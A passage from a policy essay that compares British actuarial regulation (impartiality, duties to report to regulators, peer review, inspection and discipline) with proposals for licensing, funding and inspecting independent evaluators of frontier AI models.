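The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, takes another approach. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to use independent external evaluators, in addition to their own tests, for models that pose systemic risks. The evaluators need significant expertise in the risk concerned, skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect commercial secrets. The developer decides who meets these conditions,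 so evaluators have no official approval that a regulator could withdraw.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who approves the auditor | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December | Each company chooses its own | Nothing in law |
| FRONTIER Act (licensed IVOs) | Bill, referred to committees in July | Under Secretary of Commerce | Mandatory assessments of very large developers; immunity from most claims |
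| Connecticut pilot | Enacted in spring 2026 | State consumer protection department | Certificates that help developers in court |
| California SB 813 | Failed | Attorney general | Certificates that would have shielded developers from tort claims |
| Virginia study | Commission told to study the model | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | The developer, using the code's criteria | Evaluations that count towards compliance with the code |

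### Licensing an organisation or a person

The American licences would all go to organisations, whereas the law on pension schemes requires a named person. Licensing organisations makes sense for AI work because an assessment usually needs a team of specialists. Desai similarly notes that audit firms know how to examine controls and evidence, while technical evaluators understand how models behave, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. An organisation can also provide secure computers and keep records after its staff have left.

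The disadvantage is that people can carry on after their organisation loses its licence. Suppose an IVO loses its licence because its lead partner repeatedly approved weak safeguards. Under the FRONTIER Act, that partner would have signed every report, but the licensing provisions do not expressly allow the Under Secretary to stop her from signing reports at another IVO. The regulations might fill this gap, since applicants must describe their staff's qualifications. A Scheme Actuary who loses her practising certificate, by contrast, remains barred from the role even if she changes employers.

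A personal licence can also help someone resist pressure inside her own firm. A partner whose managing director wants a more favourable report could reply that softening it would put her own right to practise at risk. Without a licence, the main thing she could lose is her job, which the managing director can take away.

In insurance, the PRA supervises the insurer and separately approves its Chief Actuary. Congress could fairly easily do the same for AI evaluators through the FRONTIER Act. The Act already requires a named partner to sign, so Congress would only need to require that partner to be individually approved. The IVO would remain responsible for the work as a whole.

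### Whether there would be enough evaluators

A common worry about mandatory audits is that too few people are competent to carry them out. If the law required a signature that hardly anyone was competent to give, developers would have to stop work or accept signatures from people who were not competent. They seem much more likely to accept the signatures.

The work needs only a small profession, at least for frontier models. Suppose six developers count as very large and each needs two reports a year. If a team of ten takes three months over a report, three teams, or 30 people, could write all twelve. If each report needs twenty people for six months, the total rises to 120.

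But those 120 people would have to be both qualified and independent. AI developers want to hire the same people and can usually pay them more, and the independence rules would exclude some of those with recent ties to the industry. Training more people helps only if there are reliable methods to teach them, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what the assessor wants to measure.

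Actuaries had an easier start than AI evaluators. The Institute of Actuaries, one of the IFoA's two predecessors, dates from 1848, so Parliament could rely on a long-established profession when it told pension trustees to appoint an actuary in 1995. CDC schemes are a more encouraging example because the IFoA has been defining the specialist's skills while the schemes are still new. It could do so because the candidates were already qualified actuaries who needed to learn one more subject. AI evaluation has no such pool of people with common training.

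The American Accord makes no allowance for a shortage of evaluators, and the six companies agreed to its 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor only four weeks beforehand. The EU code lets a developer go without an external evaluator if it has searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that doesn't want to be tested could offer poor terms and report that nobody suitable had applied.

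The FRONTIER Act would delay the duty to retain an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one able to take on a client. The delay prevents a duty nobody can meet, but it doesn't prevent a shortage. If the first IVO could take on two developers and no others followed, four of the six would be breaking the law a year later. An IVO may subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, which would ease a shortage somewhat. The annual audits of large developers, however, would begin a year after the bill became law, whether or not competent auditors existed, and the auditors would have to follow "generally accepted" practices that the field has barely begun to agree on.

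A better rule would start the duty to retain an IVO only once the licensed IVOs had enough combined capacity for all the developers covered. The bill would already have the Government Accountability Office report every year on the number of licensed IVOs and how much work they could take on. The first report would be due within a year of the bill becoming law, probably before any developer had to retain an IVO, so Congress would still have time to postpone the deadline.

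## Who pays the expert and when the expert must report a client

A required signature protects the public only if the person who gives it is in a position to refuse. The motor insurer pays its Chief Actuary's salary, and a Scheme Actuary who upsets the trustees can lose her firm years of fees. British rules let the client pay the actuary, but they limit how the client can use the power this gives it and in some cases require the actuary to report the client.

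### Impartiality and speaking up

Under the impartiality principle of the Actuaries' Code, a member must not let bias, conflicts of interest or other people's undue influence compromise her judgement, or reasonably appear to compromise it. She must look out for interests that might create a conflict, and must not act while a conflict is unresolved. Under the speaking up principle, she should speak up if she has reasonable cause to believe that a course of action is unethical or unlawful. Members must also report each other's apparent misconduct to the IFoA.

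A salary is a kind of conflict of interest, so the Code can't require an actuary to have no stake at all, but other rules deal with the worst cases. Solvency UK rules generally stop an insurer from tying its Chief Actuary's bonus to the results of the business she checks. Under regulations made in 1996, a Scheme Actuary must undertake to tell the trustees about any conflict as soon as she becomes aware of it, for instance if her firm also advises the employer. When she resigns or the trustees remove her, she must either describe any connected circumstances that she thinks significantly affect the members' interests or declare that she knows of none, which makes it harder for trustees to dismiss an awkward actuary quietly.

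### The legal duties to report

Section 70 of the Pensions Act 2004 applies to trustees, employers and professional advisers, including actuaries. Any of them who has reasonable cause to believe that somebody has broken a legal duty in running a scheme must report it in writing to the Pensions Regulator, if the breach is likely to be of material significance to the regulator. The report does not breach the actuary's duty of confidence to her client, and she can face a financial penalty for failing to make it. Under section 225, a Scheme Actuary must also tell the regulator if she can't certify her calculation of the scheme's liabilities.

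For insurers, section 342 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 protects actuaries who give information to a regulator in good faith, and regulations made in 2003 require them to do so in serious cases. These provisions cover actuaries whom an insurer is required by statute to appoint, such as a With-Profits Actuary. They may not cover the Chief Actuary of a motor insurer, but the PRA's conduct standards require her, as a senior manager, to disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told.

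### A reserve the board will not raise

Suppose the Chief Actuary concludes that slower courts have made the £9 million reserve too low and that it should be £10.7 million. The PRA's rules require the insurer to have £5 million more in assets than in liabilities. It has £6 million more if the board's figure is right, but only £4.3 million more, ignoring tax, if hers is right, which would put it in breach.

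She would first check her own work, perhaps with a colleague who has not seen the first calculation. She would then take the figure to the finance director and, if that failed, to the board in writing, with the alternatives she considered and the effect on capital.

The board could have a good reason to refuse. It might know, for example, that the courts have just hired more judges. A reserve is an estimate, and directors who choose a different defensible figure have not broken the law. If their evidence persuades her that £9 million is also reasonable, she should record the disagreement and may have nothing to report. But if the directors offer no evidence and say only that a higher reserve would upset the shareholders, she has reason to believe that the insurer is understating its liabilities and lacks the capital it needs.

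An insurer must tell the PRA immediately when it finds that it has fallen below its capital requirement, so she would first press the board to do that. She could also go to the chair of the audit committee and the external auditor. If the board still refuses, she must tell the PRA herself. She doesn't have to prove that she is right, and she shouldn't wait for next quarter's figures before reporting.

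Even if she resigned, the PRA would still expect to be told what she had found. If the insurer sacked her for reporting, she could bring a claim under the Employment Rights Act 1996, which also voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure. She would be more likely to win compensation than to get her job back, and other insurers might be wary of hiring her.

### Whether actuaries use these duties

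There is little public evidence of how often actuaries report their clients. Regulators publish yearly totals of whistleblowing reports but don't show how many came from actuaries. Nobody can count the cases in which the duties to report have an effect without a report, but there are probably some, because a board that knows its actuary must go to the PRA has a reason to resolve the matter with her first.

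The best-known failure is Equitable Life, a mutual life insurer that closed to new business in 2000 after it could not cover the cost of its guarantees to policyholders. From 1991 to 1997, Roy Ranson was both its chief executive and its Appointed Actuary, the post then responsible for warning the regulator, so he would have had to report his own management. Later rules barred a With-Profits Actuary from also being the chief executive.

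### What embedded evaluators have agreed

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that METR staff would have employee-like access to the company and compared them to resident bank examiners. The comparison is generous because bank examiners, unlike METR's staff, work for the regulator.

OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its own access is not comparable.

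| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six staff | Limited by agreed scope, for six staff over four months | Selected models, tests and transcripts, for six weeks |
| What the company can have removed | Any non-public information, in METR's November report | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models |
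| What the evaluator can tell readers about it | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How the redactions affect its conclusions | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports, as Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but a company can withhold a great deal without one. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. Redaction was lighter in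 METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers and confirmed that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lets the company request delays as well as redactions. The ban on publishing Transluce's results for internal-only models is close to a veto on reporting about them, and these may be the models outsiders most need to know about.

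OpenAI also controls what assessors can use from conversations with its staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team that colleagues switched off a safety monitor for a fortnight. Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, say from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that the field has no standards yet for this kind of work.

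It would be unfair to judge these agreements only by what the public can read, because a Chief Actuary's report to her board is normally confidential too, and METR publishes far more than she does. But the PRA can read her whole report. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee provides independent oversight but is still part of the organisation under assessment. Transluce's published terms give no outside authority a right to see those findings.

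### AEF-1

The evaluators' main attempt to set their own rules is AEF-1, a standard and checklist that the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, a network of twelve research organisations. Under AEF-1, the company that provides the system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. The checklist asks, for example, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use the standard.

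In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds the checklist full of loopholes. Its employment question covers only current jobs, whereas the journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. METR could correctly answer "No" to this question even though one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the researcher's former job.

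Another gap in AEF-1 is that it bars control of an evaluator by the developer under assessment but not by that developer's rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire continue the assessment. Goodfire also seems to have an awkward tie to OpenAI itself. Mowshowitz relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

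Some of this criticism is too harsh. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could cover a job offer even if the form has no box for one, and Bak-Coleman's evidence for the job talks comes from METR's own disclosures. The Actuaries' Code is also brief and general, although the IFoA can enforce it.

The AI Evaluator Forum's September open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks for much more. Its signatories want evaluators to have the access of highly privileged employees, private conversations with relevant staff and protection from retaliation. They would allow redaction only for a limited time and to protect a few critical interests. Transluce's chief executive signed the letter in a personal capacity. Eight weeks later, Transluce announced terms with OpenAI that fall short of the letter's conditions. Accepting those terms was probably sensible, since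 the public will learn more from six weeks of restricted access than from none, and Transluce was open about the limits. The deal also shows how little bargaining power evaluators have when companies can offer the work to another evaluator or not offer it at all.

### Telling a regulator what a contract keeps secret

An actuary's contract can't override her duty to report. Embedded evaluators have no equivalent duty, and their rights are patchy.

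In the United States, a 2016 law protects people from liability under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule also bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to the agency. An evaluator who thought a developer had lied to investors about a safety test could rely on that rule. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who assess serious safety risks and report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but METR's staff are its own employees, not a developer's, so they do not seem to qualify.

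The EU's whistleblowing directive is wider. It protects contractors' staff as well as employees, nobody can sign the protection away, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It would probably help an evaluator in Dublin more than one in San Francisco. British evaluators may have the same employment protection as the Chief Actuary, but Britain has no dedicated AI regulator to receive their reports.

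Nearly all these rights depend on a suspected breach of the law. The Chief Actuary has something definite to report because the rules require her insurer to hold £5 million. If an evaluator finds that an unreleased model can design a dangerous pathogen, the developer may not have broken any law by building it. The evaluator could raise the matter with the company's board and might eventually publish a redacted account. The FRONTIER Act would require licensed verifiers to report to federal officials, which would close much of this gap for the largest developers.

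Legislators could create a narrower right sooner. It would let an evaluator tell a named public body, in confidence, about a serious danger to life, whatever her contract says and even if no one has broken a law. Companies would object that this makes embedded access riskier for them, and some might grant less of it. The objection has some force while access is voluntary. However, the information would go to officials, not competitors, so the commercial reason Anthropic gave for its redactions would mostly not apply.

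### Reducing dependence on the client

Some evaluators already refuse payment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* confirms that METR accepts none for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either. Evaluators that refuse fees need other funding, and Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the Forum's members rely on philanthropists with links to the AI industry. They also still depend on developers for access. An evaluator that publishes a damning report may never be given access again, which could hurt more than losing a fee if its reputation rests on seeing inside frontier developers.

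Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and Brundage and colleagues want to make it mandatory for financial relationships. But readers don't know how far to discount an opinion from someone with a conflict of interest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which advisers helped other people guess the value of coins in a jar, and some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive inflated their advice more than those who didn't, and the guessers did not correct for it enough. A laboratory game is weak evidence about professionals with reputations to protect, but it is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

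Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. OpenAI's protocols already include some. Long ones would shrink an already small field. If 30 of the 120 evaluators in the earlier estimate had left a developer within the past two years, a two-year ban would remove a quarter of the workforce, including some of the people who best understand how these companies work. Bak-Coleman describes a useful compromise from American cardiology, where experts with relevant ties can discuss a guideline but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, a recent OpenAI employee could advise on where to look without signing the conclusions.

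A third party could choose the evaluator instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would provide accreditation and funding, because safety claims now rest on tests run by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. A levy on all developers could provide the money, much as insurers' fees help pay for the PRA.

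An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, provides good evidence for this combination. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accuracy. They were 80 per cent less likely than auditors under the old system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories then polluted less.

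The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve by itself. Rechecking would also be harder for AI, because a second team can measure smoke from the same chimney, but two teams might reasonably disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Random assignment would waste scarce specialists if it sent a biosecurity team to study cyberattacks, so the clearinghouse would need some discretion over assignments. The clearinghouse would then become the client every evaluator had to please, and the developers paying the levy would lobby over its budget and who ran it. Those pressures would probably still be weaker than today's, because no single developer could punish an evaluator by hiring another.

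The Institute for Law and AI would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at stake would assess the risk. A verifier that wrongly approves a model might lose its licence, but an insurer that misjudges the risk would have to pay the claims.

This works best for harms that are common enough to produce claims. Suppose a developer needs $1 billion of cover against a disaster with a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. A careful insurer must charge at least $1 million a year. A careless one that puts the chance at one in 10,000 might charge $100,000. It would have about a 99 per cent chance of going ten years without a claim (0.999¹⁰). Developers would choose their insurers, so the careful one could lose its customers long before anyone found out it was right. An insurer whose cover stops at $1 billion also has no financial reason to care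 whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion, and it pays nothing if the courts decide the developer was not liable.

Motor insurers risk their own capital when they set a reserve, but British regulators still want an actuary to check the reserve and to tell them if the board won't listen.

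## Review of work when nobody has complained

A disciplinary scheme that acts only on complaints will probably miss many mistakes, because the people who rely on actuaries' figures can't check them. Some checks on British actuaries therefore don't depend on a complaint.

| Check | Who takes part | What the reviewer sees | After a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Every IFoA member must consider it | Work in progress | The actuary can correct the work; ignoring the standard may be misconduct |
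| IFoA thematic reviews | Volunteers | Examples that organisations submit | Private feedback; anonymous findings in a public report |
| FRC reviews | Volunteers | Reports and records on a set topic | Private feedback; referral for discipline only in the most serious cases |
| Quality Assurance Scheme | Employers that apply | Policies, interviews and some files | Three months to fix required matters; the IFoA can refuse or remove accreditation |

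### A second pair of eyes

The IFoA's *APS X2* (2026) requires every member to consider whether someone else should review the work she is responsible for. She should arrange a review if one is appropriate and proportionate. She must also consider *independent peer review*, by someone who has no other part in the work and could have taken responsibility for it. The case for independent review is stronger when the work is difficult or a lot depends on it. The reviewer should see the work early enough to change the result.

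The IFoA's *Review of Actuarial Work* (2026) allows a colleague from another team to act as the independent reviewer, even if the colleague is not an actuary. A climate scientist, for example, may be the best person to check a climate model. But the colleague has the same employer, so the reviewer is less independent than the term might suggest. The guidance also warns that differences in seniority can discourage people from challenging each other.

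Challenge from outsiders, such as an insurer's auditor and the actuary who advises the auditor, can also count as review. The IFoA used to require the advising actuary on life insurance audits to hold a practising certificate, but dropped the requirement in April 2024.

The value of a review depends on what the reviewer checks. At the motor insurer, a colleague who checked only the arithmetic would divide £6 million by 0.40 and approve the £9 million reserve. She would learn that the courts had slowed down only if she asked where the 40 per cent came from. The IFoA's guidance lists both checks as possible parts of a review, so a file marked "reviewed" may have had either one.

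In one of the guidance's case studies, a finance director wants a generative AI tool to check data and set assumptions. The director also expects to save on review, because the AI "can be trusted" after testing. The IFoA replies that the actuary remains responsible whatever tool she uses, and must decide about review in the same way as before.

It is hard to check afterwards whether members have followed the standard. They must be able to justify their decisions about review, but APS X2 does not explicitly require them to write those decisions down. In another case study, a partner in a small consultancy looks back at a recent, complicated file and can't tell whether anyone reviewed the work. The IFoA suggests, but does not require, putting a note in each file and checking some closed files every year.

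### Reviews that organisations volunteer for

The IFoA reviews finished work on one topic at a time in its thematic reviews. More than 60 organisations, from sole practitioners to global insurers, had taken part by mid-2024, according to the IFoA's *Thematic Review Programme*.

*Pension scheme design* (Gordon, 2025) examined 41 pieces of advice from 11 organisations about changes to members' pensions. The overall standard was good, but the actuaries did not always explain how a change would affect members. They always covered pensions tax, which tends to affect people with larger pensions. Most of the advice did not mention means-tested benefits, which a pensioner on a low income might lose by taking a lump sum. A complaints system would probably have missed this, because a pensioner who loses housing benefit is unlikely to trace the loss to an actuary's report to the trustees.

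The finding that standards were good is weaker evidence because the organisations chose to take part and submitted their own examples, so a careless firm could stay away. Gordon also did not try to decide whether each example complied with the technical standards.

Other thematic reviews are more like surveys of what actuaries do. After the IFoA's *Actuarial involvement in climate and sustainability work* (2025), for example, Pensions Age's *Actuaries ramp up pension climate work as tail risks become ‘expected outcomes’* reported that climate had become part of most core areas of pensions work. For a 2024 review of pensions on divorce, the IFoA surveyed family lawyers who use actuaries' reports, because lawyers can say whether they understood a report even though they can't check its calculations.

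The FRC's reviewers check compliance with its technical standards, but its *Technical Actuarial Standards Application Review* says they do not validate data, assumptions, calculations, models or judgements. They could therefore confirm that the motor actuary had explained her 40 per cent without asking whether the figure was right.

In the FRC's pilot reviews, some pensions records were too thin for an outside expert to assess the actuary's judgements, and some actuaries had written their records after finishing the work. Records for insurance work were consistently better, which the FRC linked to the stricter regulation of insurers. This is modest evidence that people keep better records when a regulator might ask to see them.

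In 2018 the IFoA proposed a tougher measure, regular reviews of practising certificate holders' work. The IFoA's *Consultation Responses* (2018) shows that 58 per cent of respondents did not think the scheme was reasonable. Certificate holders opposed the focus on their own work by 58 per cent to 32, while other respondents supported it by 42 per cent to 29. The respondents chose to reply, so they may not represent the whole membership, but people generally seemed to oppose the parts that would apply to them.

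The IFoA then went ahead with thematic reviews and put off the regular reviews while it looked for alternatives, according to its *Actuarial Monitoring Scheme Update From Regulation Board*.

### Accrediting the employer

The Quality Assurance Scheme accredits employers, not individual actuaries. Kerr and Ong-Seng (2025), in *Update on the Quality Assurance Scheme (QAS)*, counted 41 accredited organisations at the end of October 2025. These employed about 30 per cent of the IFoA's UK members, but 85 per cent of those with a UK Scheme Actuary certificate, who sign off pension valuations.

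According to the IFoA's *Quality Assurance Scheme* (2025), the first assessment visit lasts between three and a half and ten days, depending on the employer. Assessors usually return after about three years, and the employer must apply again after six. They interview staff, from the person in charge of actuarial work to students, and agree with the employer beforehand whom they will interview. They may ask for evidence from project files, but only to see whether the employer applies its policies, "not to audit the quality of the actuarial work itself". An employer with an excellent peer review policy could therefore pass even if its reviewers kept missing the same mistake.

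A specialist also reviews one topic each year at every accredited employer. In 2024–25 the topic was quality assurance. Each employer received its own report, and the IFoA planned to share an anonymised overall report with the employers' quality representatives. The IFoA redacted parts of Kerr and Ong-Seng's update, and the published version has much more on the scheme's coverage than on the assessors' findings.

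The IFoA planned a pilot, starting in December 2025, to simplify practising certificate applications for staff of accredited organisations. That would reduce paperwork, but it would also give more weight to accreditation, which does not involve assessing the work itself.

### Inspectors who choose the files

The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) carries out the scheme's assessment visits for the IFoA. It also monitors firms that audit companies, and in that role it does judge the work. In 2024 it made 401 visits and reviewed 790 audits, according to ICAEW's *Audit Monitoring Report 2025* (2025).

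Accountancy Age's *One in ten audits flagged for ‘major improvements’* (2025) reported that 67 per cent of the audits the ICAEW reviewed were good or generally acceptable and 10 per cent needed significant improvement. The ICAEW tends to pick more complex audits and visits different firms each year, so the figures don't describe the average audit. They are still more informative about bad work than anything the voluntary actuarial reviews can provide.

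Similar reviews of actuaries need not be a huge undertaking. *The Financial Reporting Council’s report on its supervision of the professional bodies* (2026) recorded 1,082 practising certificate holders at the end of 2025. Reviewing one piece of work by each of them every six years, the statutory cycle for many audit firms, would mean about 180 reviews a year.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of listed companies. Congress created it in 2002, after Enron collapsed. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose which audits to examine and can demand the working papers, and a firm that refuses to cooperate can lose the right to audit listed companies. The PCAOB publishes the deficiencies it finds in audits without naming the clients. It publishes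 its criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm doesn't deal with them within a year.

### Whether inspection improves audits

The effect of inspection is hard to measure when nearly every auditor of a listed company is subject to it. However, some foreign governments barred the PCAOB from inspecting local audit firms that had SEC-registered clients. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* compares these auditors with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect.

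Compared with auditors not open to inspection, those open to it more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed less sign of manipulating profits. The two groups had not differed observably before inspections began, which makes inspection a more likely explanation for these differences. They appeared both in countries with their own audit regulator and in countries without one.

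These are indirect measures of quality, though. Auditors who fear an inspector might issue more warnings without getting better at spotting trouble. The countries that blocked inspections may have changed in other ways at the same time.

*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* helps with the first of these problems by comparing each audit firm with itself as the inspectors' criticism rose and fell, after allowing for changes that affected all firms in the same year. When inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm went on to give more clients an adverse opinion on their controls. It also gave more adverse opinions to clients whose accounts contained misstatements at the time, so at least some of the extra warnings were deserved. The study shows how auditors respond to criticism, but it has no uninspected group, so it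 can't show how they would behave if nobody inspected them.

*Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* measures what happened to companies after their auditor received a report with no deficiencies. They raised additional outside capital equal to 1.4 per cent of their assets and increased investment by 0.5 per cent of their assets. The effects were larger in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors. Investors and lenders evidently found the reports useful, but this does not prove that the audits had improved.

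The three studies are fairly good evidence that compulsory inspection changes how auditors behave and how much others trust them. They are weaker evidence about which part of the system causes these changes, since the PCAOB both chooses the files and publishes what it finds. They also concern a profession with detailed standards for inspectors to apply.

### Repeating an AI evaluation

An inspector of AI evaluations would have one advantage over the PCAOB, because she could run the test again. Suppose a second team repeats the earlier 200 attempts to break into a simulated network, using the same version of the AI system and the same tools, time limits and permissions. The first team had no successes and the second has three.

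The two results may still be consistent. If both teams had the same true success rate, the second team would get all three successes about one time in eight. If there were eight successes instead, the chance of the second team getting all of them would be less than one in 200, and the teams should look for something they did differently.

Repeating the test would catch a broken tool or a wrong setting. It would not reveal that the simulated network was unrealistic, because both teams would have used it. To check that, the second team would need to design its own test of the same ability. The equivalent at the motor insurer would be questioning the 40 per cent instead of redoing the division. A new test would cost more, and it would be harder to tell whether a difference in results came from the AI system or from the tests.

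The inspector could check the scoring without running anything. Suppose two teams independently mark the logs of 200 attempts at another task. Each counts ten successes, but only four are the same. The teams agree on 188 logs, or 94 per cent, which sounds impressive. But if each team had picked its ten at random, they would still have agreed on about 90.5 per cent. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

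(0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A score of 0.37 would suggest that the definition of success was too vague or that one team applied it badly.

If 20 of the 200 runs crashed, an inspector who reads 30 logs at random has a better than 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one crash, but she has only a 15 per cent chance of finding a single success that the scorer missed. She should therefore also read the logs of the runs in which the system got furthest, and check that the evaluator hasn't left any runs out.

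Test conditions can make a large difference to a model's score. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10 per cent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, and the two had also used different sets of problems. The gap therefore doesn't show that either result was wrong.

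The same year, government testers from Singapore, the UK, Japan and several other places jointly tested AI agents on public benchmarks. They focused on methodological problems rather than the models' scores. Neither case settles how often two competent teams with the same access would reach the same conclusion about the same model.

### Changing models, confidential access and cost

If a developer updates its model in April, a team that repeats a March evaluation is testing a different model. The simplest remedy is for the developer to keep an exact copy of the model, the test software and the settings until the review period ends. The second team could also start before the first publishes, as APS X2 requires for actuaries, so that its results can still change the conclusions.

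Brundage and colleagues suggest periodically reviewing things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes fastest. They also want audit procedures to be automated and reproducible wherever feasible, which would make repeat audits much cheaper.

Access is harder to arrange. Every extra team increases the risk of a leak, and the second team may compete with the first for work. Actuaries had the same worry in 2018, when 72 per cent of the organisations that responded thought the IFoA's monitoring proposals did not deal adequately with confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An inspector could work the same way, but the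 developer would probably have to agree to this in the evaluator's original contract, because the evaluator can't easily bring in an inspector after its own access has ended.

Repeating every evaluation would roughly double the cost of testing, but inspectors could repeat a few chosen at random. If an evaluator completes 12 evaluations a year and each has a one-in-ten chance of selection, she has about a 72 per cent chance of being inspected at least once that year (1 − 0.9¹²). If she couldn't predict which evaluations would be chosen, she would have to do all 12 carefully. Inspectors could save more by checking the logs first and rerunning only the tests that the conclusion depended on.

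Random selection works only if the evaluator and the developer can't refuse. The PCAOB has the legal power to require cooperation, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditors.

Competent teams can disagree, so a different result from the second team should not automatically count against the first. The inspector should start by checking whether the first report gave the tools, time limits and scoring rules. If it did, the teams have a reasonable chance of finding out why their results differ. If it left them out, a disciplinary panel could criticise the omission without deciding which team was right.

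## Complaints, hearings and penalties

The IFoA can penalise an actuary for leaving something out of a report. Suppose the motor insurer's Chief Actuary knew that the courts had slowed down, didn't mention it, and told the board that £9 million was enough. A disciplinary panel would ask what she knew, what she told the board, and whether a competent actuary would have said more.

### From complaint to case report

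Under the IFoA's *General Disciplinary Regulations*, any person or organisation can complain about a named member or former member. A policyholder, the insurer's auditor or a junior colleague could report the Chief Actuary. The IFoA can also start a case itself. The Head of Disciplinary Investigations checks whether the complaint could amount to misconduct, whether there is a reasonable prospect of proving it, and whether another body or a court should deal with it first. A complaint that fails any of these checks goes to an Assessment Panel, which can reject it. If the panel rejects it, the complainant has 14 days to ask for a second panel.

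The IFoA's *Investigating complaints and allegations* defines misconduct as conduct that "falls significantly short of the standards of behaviour, integrity, competence or professional judgment" that other members or the public could reasonably expect. The word "significantly" excludes ordinary mistakes, such as mistyping a figure and correcting it the next day. Hiding a known risk would probably count as misconduct. The definition covers members' private lives as well as their work.

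A case manager investigates, sometimes with the help of an actuary from a standing pool. The IFoA's *Disciplinary Scheme of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries* requires the Chief Actuary and every other member to cooperate. A fellow actuary who had checked her model could therefore face a complaint himself if he refused to answer questions. The finance director could refuse without that risk unless he was also a member.

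In urgent cases a panel can suspend an actuary's membership or practising certificate for up to six months at a time while the investigation continues. The IFoA did not apply for any such suspension in the two years to May 2025.

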